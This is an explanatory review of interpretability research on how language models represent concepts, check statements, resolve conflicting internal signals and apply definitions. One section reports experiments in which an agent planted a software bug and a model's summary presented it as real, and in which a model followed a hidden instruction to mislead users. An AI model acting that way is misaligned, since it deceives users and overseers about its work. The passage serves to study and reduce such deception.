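Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, made the best-known claim that models use separate mechanisms, in remarks to MIT Technology Review in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Anthropic found that Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one for confirming that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Batson compared a model that contradicts itself to a book that recommends pizza on page 5 and pasta on page 17, where it makes no sense to ask which recommendation is the book's real opinion.

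The technical work that best matches this claim is narrower. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", then "No" when they replaced "yellow" with "red". They found no clear evidence that the model first worked out the colour of a banana and then compared it with the stated colour, as they had expected.

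They found two groups of attention heads instead. An attention head is a unit within an attention layer that chooses which earlier positions to read from and copies information from them. It chooses by scoring each earlier position. For the position of "yellow" looking back at "banana", the score is

score = x_yellowᵀ W x_banana

where the two x's are the residual stream at those positions and W is a matrix fixed by training. If each x is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, so the researchers could see which pairs raised or lowered it.

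In what the researchers call concordance heads, the pairing of "banana" with "yellow" raised the score and its pairing with "red" lowered it. Discordance heads showed the reverse. When a concordance head attends to "banana", it activates a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes", while a discordance head activates a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No". In the prompt about yellow bananas, the researchers then strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one, only in the input to these heads, and the model's answer changed to "No".

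The same heads helped the model check sums. When it was asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5 was active at "23", and this matched the "5" earlier in the prompt. When the researchers changed the 5 to a 6, the mismatch engaged the discordance heads. The model did not seem to compute 23 and compare it with the stated answer.

This is good evidence that the model can check a statement without first producing the answer. But Kamath and colleagues did not trace what happens when someone asks what colour a banana is, so they have not shown that recall works differently from checking or that the two are unconnected. The heads read the vector at "banana" after earlier layers have processed it, and those layers may have added the fact that bananas are yellow. If so, recalling and checking would draw on the same knowledge and differ only in their later steps.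 Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary and say it isn't yet clear how many kinds of property the heads can check.

### Adding correctly and accepting a wrong sum

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examined both halves of such a pair in smaller models. The researchers gave four models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, its mathematical version, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3-mini) short solutions to word problems and had them judge whether each solution was valid. A typical solution states that 5 + 8 = 13 and concludes that Jane has 13 apples. The researchers inserted an error in the sum, in the conclusion or in both.

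When only one of the two numbers was wrong, average accuracy ranged from about 60% for the general-purpose Qwen model to 99% for the mathematical one. A pair of solutions counted as correct only if the model rejected the faulty solution and accepted the sound one. When both numbers had the same error ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"), all four models had great difficulty. The general-purpose Qwen model scored 12.4%, mostly because it called the faulty solutions valid. Yet all four models predicted the correct sum every time when completing the equation themselves.

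To find out why, Bertolazzi and colleagues searched for the connections between components that most influenced the verdict. Between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce each model's behaviour on a given type of problem. Many of them involved attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond when the digits of the sum match the digits of the conclusion. These heads compare the two written numbers without doing any arithmetic, so they don't detect an error when the same wrong number appears in both places. The connections that mattered for computing the sum were mostly in higher layers, and a probe could recover the correct sum only there.

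The paper calls this a structural dissociation between computing and checking. The test may have exaggerated the dissociation, because the researchers located the checking connections using solutions with a single error, where the task requires only comparing the two written numbers. Timing also separates the two processes, since the model checks in the middle layers, before it has finished computing the sum. Similarly, a model that recalled Anya's birth month too late could not judge whether it was even.

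One intervention supports this explanation. The Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so at the first digit of the sum the model is predicting the second. By layer 22 at that position, the model had computed that the second digit should be 3, but the text had a 6. The researchers took the residual stream from that layer and position and added it to layer 1 at the position of the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by around 81 percentage points, and accuracy on solutions with one error did not drop much. The improvement can't come from a general bias towards answering "invalid", because accuracy also depended on accepting the correct solutions.

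Computing and checking therefore used different connections, but the checking part could use the computed result if it arrived early enough. If the two had encoded the sum in unrelated formats, the transplanted activation should not have helped. So we can't infer from separate mechanisms that a model has two incompatible representations of the same thing. The study covers only single-digit addition in models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and its method for ranking connections is an approximation that may miss some.

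### The case for several representations

A more general argument for separate representations is that ordinary training does not reward networks for storing a concept only once. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, call the result a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network splits one regularity into unconnected pieces, and entangled if changing one thing also disturbs unrelated things.

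They demonstrated this on small networks that each draw a single picture by computing the colour of each point from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then trained other networks with gradient descent, the standard method, to reproduce those pictures. The two kinds of network drew nearly identical skulls, but changing a single weight in the evolved network could open and close the skull's mouth, while changing a weight in the trained network usually distorted the picture in ways that made no sense.

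If language models are fractured in this way, a model could apply the rule for comparing decimals to some pairs but not others, or state it in one context and ignore it in the next. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have this problem, but they did not demonstrate it in large models. A network that has to draw one skull gains nothing from representing the mouth as a unit, because it never has to draw the mouth in another position. A language model is trained on the same concepts in millions of different sentences, so it benefits more from reusing what it has learned. The evolved networks were also unusual because people had selected them for interesting variations.

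Zhang goes further and claims that the transformer architecture itself separates the pathway for stating a rule from the pathway for carrying it out, which the paper calls "computational split-brain syndrome". Part of the evidence comes from t-SNE plots, which reduce high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep similar vectors close together. Instructions and their execution form separate clusters in these plots.

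But a general question about how to compare decimals and a request to compare 9.9 with 9.11 differ in vocabulary, length and the kind of reply they need, so their activations should form two clusters whether or not the model uses the same knowledge for both. A t-SNE plot mainly preserves which points are neighbours, so it can easily hide a small component that both clusters share. The plots also don't show that the separation causes any errors.

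The claim about the architecture also fits poorly with how much transformers vary. In Zhang's own multiplication test, Claude Sonnet 4 solved the five-digit problems that GPT-4o nearly always got wrong. Without any change to their architecture, the models Bertolazzi and colleagues tested could check a sum properly once they had the result early enough. The limit on how much a transformer can compute in one pass would explain many of the errors even if there were no permanent split between stating rules and following them.

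Models can encode closely related things separately. Other researchers have found that chat models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from their decision to refuse it. Fine-tuning's effect on Llama's definitions and Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 also fit the view that models learn to talk about a task separately from learning to do it.

### Concepts shared across languages

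There is good evidence that models represent some of the content of French and Chinese sentences in a common form, even though the sentences would form two clear clusters in a t-SNE plot. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues tested this in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) by patching activations between translation prompts, mainly in Llama 2 7B. One prompt might ask the model to translate a German word into Italian, and another to translate a French word with a different meaning into Chinese.

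Copying an activation from a middle layer of the first run into the second could change the language of the answer without changing the concept, so that the model gave the second word in Italian. Copying from a later layer changed the concept too. The model evidently determines the language and the concept in different layers and can combine either language with either concept.

The researchers then averaged the activations for one concept over prompts in several languages and inserted the average into a new prompt. The model translated slightly better with this average than without it. If each language had its own unrelated representation of the concept, the model should not have been able to use the average.

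*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) tests a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a task that adds a step of reasoning. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, its middle layers contained patterns for the English words "big" and "bigger". Replacing these with the patterns for "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer from the Chinese for "big" to the Chinese for "long".

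These experiments show that wide differences in wording don't rule out a shared representation. They don't show that explaining and classifying share one, because the model's task is the same in every language. It names the concept or a related word, which a person could do for "sonnet" in five languages without being able to recognise a sonnet.

### The words a model is poised to say

Gurnee and colleagues replaced "big" with "long" using a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each word in the vocabulary, it finds a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to output that word, now or later. They built it mainly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

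If we change the residual stream slightly at one layer, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and at later ones. For small changes the relation is nearly linear, so a matrix, the Jacobian, can describe it. The researchers computed this matrix for many positions in 1,000 texts and averaged the results:

J = average of ∂(final vector, here or later) / ∂(vector at this layer)

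For an activation h, they then scored every word in the vocabulary:

word scores = U J h

where U holds the weights of the unembedding step. (The actual calculation also rescales J h before multiplying by U.) A word with a high score is one that the activation tends to make the model say across many contexts, even if it isn't about to say it in this one.

The lens differs from a simple forecast of the next word because it averages over contexts. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Usually no more than about 25 of these word patterns are noticeably active at once. The paper calls activations made up of a few such patterns the J-space. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

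To test whether the patterns affect the output, the researchers measured how strongly an activation pointed along the patterns for two words, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step like this one, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for each of the two larger models.

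### One representation of France

The researchers also tested whether several tasks use the same internal pattern. In prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, they replaced the model's pattern for "France" with its pattern for "China", and the model gave the answers for China. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper for general readers, takes this to mean that all the questions draw on one shared representation of France, since changing one of several separate copies would have left the other answers unchanged.

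That goes too far, because the researchers made the exchange at every position in the prompt and across a band of layers. If several copies each resembled the pattern for the word "France", the exchange could have altered them all at once. The word was also in the prompt, so the exchange may have acted much like replacing the word itself.

The example is also one of the more successful ones. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Many of the failures occurred where the pattern for the original word was already weak, which could mean that the model represents those concepts in a form that the lens misses.

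A different experiment came closer to testing explanation. The researchers recorded the residual stream just before the model answered prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]", and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into the part in the J-space, which held about 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Then they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts moved the swapped-in item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%.

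A pattern that the model forms when it is about to explain a concept can therefore control what it says in another task. This is the closest the study comes to patching from explaining to classifying. But the second task only required the model to name something, so it isn't surprising that the part of an activation most closely tied to words had the most influence on which word the model named.

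### Naming a property and using it

Other experiments compared naming a property with acting on it. In one, the researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and asked it to name the language, use the language to answer another question, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. For each task, they swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the pattern for "French". In a second experiment, the model read text with lines of a fixed width, and the researchers swapped the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties.

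| Property | Task | Does the lens show the property? | Does the exchange change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Name it | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Name a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Language | Say whether the language switches | Yes | Almost never |
| Line width | State it | Yes | Yes |
| Line width | Give the first letter of the number | Yes | Yes |
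| Line width | Continue with correct line breaks | Almost never | No |

After the exchange, the model described the Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another example, the line width was about 46 characters, and the model gave it as 65 after the exchange but still broke the lines in the right place. These results resemble the mismatch between explaining and classifying, because the model stated a property incorrectly while still using it correctly.

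The results for line width are more convincing than those for language. The researchers swapped the number patterns at every position but the language patterns only in the question, so the model could still get the language to write in by attending to the passage. The question about switching languages, the only yes-or-no judgement in the table, is also a weak test. The researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. Even if the swap made the model treat French as the passage's language, most of the text would not be in French, so the model should answer "Yes" with or without the swap.

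The language experiment also used only eight passages, and the line-width experiment only 11. Within those limits, the evidence suggests that the model encodes a property in at least two ways, one for talking and reasoning about it and one for routine use. The two are connected. When the question required the line width, the number appeared in the J-space, although it had been almost absent when the model only had to break the lines.

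Gurnee and colleagues compare this with Bogdan and Lindsey's finding that models represent the same facts about a person in different formats, depending on whether the text is discussing that person now or did so earlier. The model could use only the format for the current person to answer direct questions about those facts.

### What survives when the patterns are suppressed

The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At every position across a range of layers, they removed the ten most active word patterns, except any whose word was among the ten most likely next tokens. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks.

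The removal had almost no effect on classifying the sentiment of a text, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, finding the odd one out, answering multiple-choice exam questions or extracting answers from a passage, even when it covered the widest range of layers. Performance fell to near zero on questions that required an unstated intermediate step. On summarising, translating, completing analogies, answering trivia questions and writing sonnets, it fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

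If explaining depended on the J-space and classifying did not, a model could give a correct definition using one set of patterns and a wrong label using another. The study supports at most one half of the double dissociation needed to show that the two are separate in this way. To complete it, the researchers would need an intervention that damaged classification but left the model able to write and reason. Without that evidence, the simplest explanation is that choosing from a few short answers is easier than composing a summary or a poem, and so survives more damage.

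The exemption for likely next words may also have protected the classifications. When the model is about to answer a question on sentiment, "positive" and "negative" are probably both among its most likely next tokens, so the procedure would leave their patterns in place. When the model starts to define a sonnet, "rhyme" or "fourteen" may not be among them, so the procedure could remove their patterns. The exemption can't fully explain the results, because the model still failed the questions with an unstated intermediate step, which also had short answers.

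That failure suggests that whether a task needs an intermediate step matters more than the form of the answer. Judging sentiment requires no stated criteria, and training provides many examples of it. Classifying a poem as a sonnet by the textbook definition is more like the tasks on which performance collapsed, because the model has to retrieve the criteria, count the lines, compare the rhymes and combine the results. If it can classify poems just as well without its J-space, it is probably recognising them by familiar features rather than applying the definition. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, so whether sonnet classification does would have to be tested.

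None of the 14 tasks asked the model to state a concept's criteria, so the study does not directly test explanation against classification. It only suggests a way to interpret the mismatch. A simple follow-up experiment would be to swap the patterns for two poetic forms, then ask the model to define one form and classify a poem. If only the definition changed, the two tasks would depend on different patterns. If both changed, they would share at least one pattern.

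### Teaching a model to state principles

One result in the paper more clearly supports the view that explaining and classifying use the same representation. The researchers took 10,000 tasks that Haiku 4.5 had partly completed, interrupted each with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained the model to reply with a reflection on the relevant ethical principles. They did not train it on how to continue the task.

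They then tested the model without any such question. In each of 27 cases, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself. Another model scored the summaries from 0 for openly admitting that the bug was planted to 1 for presenting it as real. The average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 afterwards. When the researchers suppressed 176 word patterns related to ethics and reflection, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25.

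In a second test, the model was given a hidden instruction to mislead users. Training lowered its deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and suppressing 63 word patterns then raised it only to 0.23. Suppressing the patterns in the original model also raised its score, from 0.38 to 0.48. This second result is less specific to the training, since the patterns evidently mattered before it as well.

Training the model to state principles changed how it acted even when it wasn't stating them, and on the first test the change depended almost entirely on patterns tied to the words it had learned to say. This would be hard to explain if stating a principle and acting on it used wholly separate representations. But the principles were broad, such as honesty, and the model acted on them by writing a report. Applying the exact criteria for a sonnet to a poem is a different task, and GPT-3's near misses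 with "broke" and "sharp" show that a model's words and behaviour can be loosely connected even when it gets the precise condition wrong.

### Commentary and replication

Anthropic published the paper with commentary on its broader implications from invited experts in neuroscience, philosophy and the interpretability of language models. Much of the paper draws a comparison with theories of consciousness in which information becomes available for speech and reasoning once it enters a shared workspace. Someone could reject that comparison and still accept the results of the exchanges and removals.

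The paper lists several weaknesses of the lens. The lens assigns patterns only to single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It shows which concepts are active but not how the model relates them, and some of its readouts make no sense to a human. It also shows little in roughly the first third of the layers, which could mean either that these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or that the lens can't read them. These limits matter especially for definitions, because a readout with "sonnet", "fourteen" and "lines" would not show whether the model represented fourteen lines as a requirement or only as the length of the poem it was given.

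Anthropic's researchers ran these experiments on the company's own models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic has released code for the main methods, and a demonstration on the website Neuronpedia displays the lens's readouts for open models. Independent researchers can use these readouts to check whether other models contain similar word patterns, but to confirm that the patterns control some tasks and not others, they would have to repeat the exchanges and removals on models they can alter.

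## When internal signals conflict, what decides the output?

Even if a model uses the same representation of a concept to explain it and to classify examples, many other signals also influence the label. A model may detect that a poem breaks the rules for sonnets but also respond to its old-fashioned vocabulary, and the label depends on which influence is stronger. Researchers have traced several conflicts of this kind, but only one, the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11, involves a judgment whose criteria a model could also be asked to explain. The others involve recalled facts, refusals and negated questions, so they are relevant to explanation and classification only by analogy.

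### How contributions add up

The final vector at the last position is the starting vector plus everything the attention layers and perceptrons have added there. Since the logit margin is a weighted sum of this vector, we can split it into one part per component:

m = u · x₀ + (u · a₁ + u · p₁) + … + (u · a_L + u · p_L)

Here x₀ is the starting vector, a and p are the attention and perceptron outputs of the L layers, and u is the YES weights minus the NO weights. Positive terms push the answer towards YES and negative ones towards NO, and the side with the larger total magnitude determines the answer.

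The formula leaves out a step in which a typical model, before unembedding, divides the final vector by a measure of its overall size. This divisor depends on all the contributions together, so to measure them separately, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, hold it at its value from the original run. Dividing by a positive number changes the size of the margin but not its sign, so this step can't change which of two answers scores higher.

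Suppose a model has to judge a poem with fourteen lines and Elizabethan vocabulary but no rhymes. The table shows invented contributions to the model's margin under two wordings of the question.

| Contribution | "Is this poem a sonnet?" | "Does this poem meet the formal requirements of a sonnet?" |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to famous sonnets | +2.5 | +1.6 |
| Missing rhymes | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| General bias towards YES | +0.3 | +0.3 |
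| Total | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Answer | YES (wrong) | NO (right) |

The model represents the missing rhymes under both wordings, so a probe could find that information either way. The second wording only changes how much each signal affects the output. The model might also define a sonnet perfectly both times, because resemblance to famous sonnets wouldn't make a definition worse.

Changing the decision threshold wouldn't fix this error. A genuine sonnet in modern slang might get −1.5 for resemblance, +1.8 for its rhymes and +0.3 from the bias. Its total of +0.6 would be lower than the unrhymed poem's, so any threshold that excluded the poem would also exclude the sonnet.

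The contributions are also less independent than they appear in the table. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. If two contributions are the same length, the second then cancels about a fifth of the first. The researchers also found that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution.

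These reversals were most common on tokens such as numbers and punctuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break triggered an average of 12.4 reversals, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Chat prompts often end with a line break, so the position that produces a one-word label may be one of the more heavily corrected positions.

The sum in the formula remains exact, but a layer may cancel a large contribution from the layer before it. These reversals are strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and some may lie in directions that don't affect the answer's score.

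### Bible verses and decimals

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, investigated the decimal error by looking at individual neurons, the units that make up a perceptron layer. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a fine-tuned language model write a short description of what activates each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The laboratory then built Monitor, an interface that uses these descriptions to show what is active when the model answers a question. In the conference talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt listed the mistaken claim that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11 among the puzzles the laboratory had studied with Monitor.

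The active neurons included groups associated with Bible verses and with the attacks of September 11. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and the date 9/11 comes after 9/8, so both associations favour treating 9.11 as larger than 9.8. When the researchers suppressed such neurons, the model could give the right answer.

This result fits the idea that an irrelevant association outweighed a procedure the model had learned. But the question has only two plausible answers, so weakening anything that favours 9.11 could produce 9.8 even if the model wasn't applying the decimal procedure. Testing pairs such as 9.2 and 9.5, which have the same order as verses and as decimals, would help distinguish these explanations. Accuracy on these pairs should fall if the suppressed neurons supplied the only ordering the model was using, but stay high if the decimal procedure is working. Suppressing an equal number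 of random neurons would show whether the choice of neurons matters.

The labels also need checking, because a neuron labeled as responding to Bible verses might respond to any pair of numbers joined by punctuation. Suppressing it would then remove more than a religious association.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' public letter, a user reports asking Llama how many r's are in "berry". The model answered zero, and Monitor showed active neurons for currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. The user saw a similarity to the decimal case, but the report covers only one question and a different error, so it does not replicate the original result.

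Sandoval's finding is more relevant. The same Llama model answers correctly in one layout and wrongly in another, even though the numbers are identical, so any association with scripture or dates should be available in both. If such an association causes the error, the layout must change either its strength or the strength of whatever opposes it, as the two wordings do in the invented example.

### A stored fact against a false statement

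Researchers have studied the components more closely in conflicts between what a model has memorised and what its prompt claims. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model can complete with "Apple", learned in training, or "Google", copied from the prompt. GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, favoured the copied word for 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

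To follow the conflict, the researchers applied the unembedding step to the residual stream after each layer, which gives a provisional score for every word. In the early layers, "Apple" scored highest at the position of "iPhone", and "Google" scored highest at its own position. Later layers brought both signals to the last position, where the lead of "Google", the copied word, grew steadily after the fifth layer. Attention contributed more to that lead than the perceptrons did.

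A few attention heads had most of the influence. Several copied "Google" from the text. Two others, in the last two layers, accounted for about 70% of the heads' total contribution in favour of "Apple". These two attended to "Google" in the prompt and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of "Apple" directly. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention to the copied word by five, the stored fact won in 50% of cases instead of 4%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia 6.9B raised the rate from 30% to 50%.

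In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results on both models but found problems with the data. The original dataset was meant to include only facts that the model could recall without the false statement, but GPT-2 could do this for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues therefore filtered the prompts again, and also wrote a version that ended with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table gives their results for GPT-2 as shares of all prompts of each type.

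| Prompt | Attention to the copied word | Stored fact | Copied word | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Normal | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Repeated sentence | Multiplied by five | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Question | Normal | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Question | Multiplied by five | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Turning the sentence into a question helped the stored fact about as much as altering the two heads did, although the two prompt types covered somewhat different facts. In the last row, altering the heads almost eliminated the copied word. But much of its share went to words that were neither the stored fact nor the copy, so suppressing a wrong answer doesn't necessarily make a model recall the right one.

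A model can therefore give the right answer because support for a competing answer has weakened. An intervention that makes a model label a poem correctly may not make it any better at applying the criteria. If the model can only answer YES or NO, we can't tell whether it applies the criteria better or the competing answer has just weakened, because there is no third answer to reveal the difference.

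The two heads' influence doesn't extend to every topic or model. Over half of the original prompts concerned cars or electronics, and many product names contain the answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" does. The early signal for the stored fact at the product's position may therefore have come from the company's name in the prompt, not from memory. That signal was weak for films and celebrities, whose names don't contain the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found no small group of heads that determined the outcome. Altering the most influential ones raised the stored fact's share only from 15% to 22%.

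A conflict between a model's stored definition of a sonnet and a different one in the prompt resembles a conflict between a stored fact and a false statement, but copying would play a smaller part in it. When a prompt falsely links the iPhone to Google, the model can copy "Google" as its answer. A new definition doesn't contain YES or NO, so the model has to apply it to the poem before it can affect the label. This may be why GPT-2 so readily followed a false statement about the iPhone, whereas Llama 2 rarely changed its verdicts when given a new definition of a category.

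### When recognising a name prevents a refusal

Components can also affect an answer by switching each other off. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model said it could find no record of him. Features related to sport supported naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them.

The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan's sport, features for known people and known answers suppress them, and the model replies "Basketball". When researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model named an apparently random sport. Inhibiting those features for Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty.

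The model can therefore recognise a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the features for known people and answers were weakly active, and strongly inhibiting them made the model decline to answer. Evidently, one part of the computation helped determine whether the model answered, and another supplied a plausible title.

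Something similar might happen with concepts. A model could recognise the word "sonnet" and give a confident verdict before checking the rhymes, just as it gave a title because Karpathy's name was familiar. Lindsey and colleagues did not test this, and their account of the refusals is incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse questions about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect.

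### The right kind of answer, but the wrong one

A model may correctly determine what kind of answer to give and still choose a wrong one. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* with questions such as "What is *not* the capital of Spain?", where any city except Madrid would be correct. After the questions were negated, the eight models still gave between 37% (Gemma 3 27B) and 71% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their previously correct answers, which were now wrong. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the models changed their answers, they gave the right kind of answer, such as another city, at least 87% of the time.

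The researchers examined the mechanism in four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. Negation shifted the residual stream at the end of the prompt in a similar direction for many different questions. It then had three effects on later components:

- Heads that retrieve "Madrid" paid less attention to "Spain".
- Other heads paid more attention to "the capital of", which supported cities in general.
- Some perceptron neurons raised the score of a favoured alternative, such as "Paris".

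Yoon and colleagues searched for two sets of directions in the residual stream, one for the kind of answer and one for the choice among answers of that kind. Changing the activations along the first set made the model favour a different kind of answer, such as a sport instead of a city, while changing them along the second made it favour another candidate of the same kind. Both sets were learned from ordinary questions. Negation left activations along the first set largely unchanged but shifted those along the second. This is a useful check because such a search could find directions that affect the answer when an experimenter changes the activations along them but that the model doesn't normally use.

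Within each category, the shift tended to favour the same answer, whatever the original answer was. If negation shifts a model towards "Paris", this helps when the question is about Spain, but not when it is about France. The models did repeat the original answer more often when it was the one the shift favoured. They also repeated it more often when they were more confident of it, even though greater confidence about which answer to avoid should make it easier to avoid.

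The researchers conclude that in the failures the suppression was active but too weak. One head in Gemma reduced its attention to words such as "Spain" from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. But when they doubled the changes in the selected neurons in the failures, the model still gave the original answer 59% of the time. Also removing the heads' contributions from the answer-related words lowered this only to 58%. So weakness in the components they identified accounts for less than half of the failures, at least at the strength they tested.

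They also trained Gemma 3 12B to make larger corrections when it was more confident. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on new questions of the type used in training, and from 47% to 85% on other benchmarks. These increases don't confirm the diagnosis, because three other training methods that did not adjust for confidence worked about as well by this measure. Two of those methods often produced the wrong kind of answer, however, and the third relied on a few stock alternatives.

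For a yes-or-no classification, the kind of answer is rarely in doubt. A model that calls an unrhymed poem a sonnet has correctly determined that it should answer YES or NO. If the analogy holds, its error lies in preferring the wrong one, and a general bias towards YES could have the same effect as the preference for Paris. Yoon and colleagues did not ask the models to explain negation, so their results don't show whether a model that repeats "Madrid" could explain what "not" requires.

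### When other components compensate

McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a component, which means removing its output or replacing it with something uninformative, can mislead researchers about whether that component decides an answer. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with outputs from other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

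We would expect the score to fall by at least the layer's direct contribution, and by more if later layers also depended on it. In most layers, it usually fell by less. In one example, after the researchers ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more than before. Later perceptrons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. With the divisor held fixed, the total change is

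change in score = change in later contributions − contribution removed

Suppose the ablated layer had contributed 3.0 to the score (these numbers are invented). If a later attention layer adds 1.2 more and the later perceptrons subtract 0.8 less, the score falls by only 1.0. An experimenter who looked only at the score would credit the layer with a third of its normal contribution.

The model had trained without dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training, so its ability to compensate for missing parts did not come from dropout. The kind of head that Ortu and colleagues found in GPT-2 may contribute. If a head lowers the score of a copied word in proportion to how strongly other heads promote it, it will lower the score less when one of those heads is missing. Patrawala and colleagues mention that other researchers have proposed this link. Their own finding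 about neighbouring layers is different, because those corrections occur in ordinary runs, with nothing removed.

Compensation is therefore another reason an ablation can have no effect even when the model was using what the experimenter removed. It may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still judge sentiment after researchers suppressed its most active word patterns.

Compensation could produce a false double dissociation. Suppose a model normally uses patterns A and B both to define sonnets and to classify them. If it has a backup for A only when classifying, removing A will impair only its definitions. If it has a backup for B only when defining, removing B will impair only its classifications. The results would suggest that the two tasks use separate representations, although both normally depend on both patterns. To detect this, the experimenter would have to measure what the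 later layers contribute to each task before and after every removal, as McGrath and colleagues did for facts.

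## What happens when the model explains first or is trained for consistency?

When a model states the right criteria but gives the wrong label, experimenters can try to make the label depend on the criteria by putting the criteria in the prompt, having the model write them before it answers, or training the model until its explanations and labels agree. Each method has raised accuracy in some models, and each also tests the four accounts of the mismatch.

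Putting the criteria in the prompt should correct many labels if explaining and classifying rely on separate representations, but few if the model has only memorised a definition. Errors should also persist if the model already computes the right label but fails to output it, although the extra text can shift a decision threshold by accident. If the test causes the errors, the criteria should help where the question was ambiguous but not where the answer key is wrong.

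### Giving the model the knowledge

In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) created Korean multiple-choice questions that require the same knowledge but differ in how hard it is to apply. They had GPT-5.5 list the rules and facts behind each of 165 exam questions, then write new questions that needed nothing outside the list. Of the new questions, 78 involve one rule, and the model must judge whether the case meets its condition. The other 209 involve two or more competing rules.

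One pair of questions concerns methods of recovering fuel residues from fire debris. In the adsorption method, charcoal captures the vapour, while in the headspace method the analyst samples the air above the debris. The answer to both questions is adsorption. In the easier one, an analyst hangs black carbon granules inside a sealed jar and then tests them. The harder one adds a hot water bath, which suggests steam distillation, and has the analyst put the carbon in a solvent, which suggests solvent extraction.

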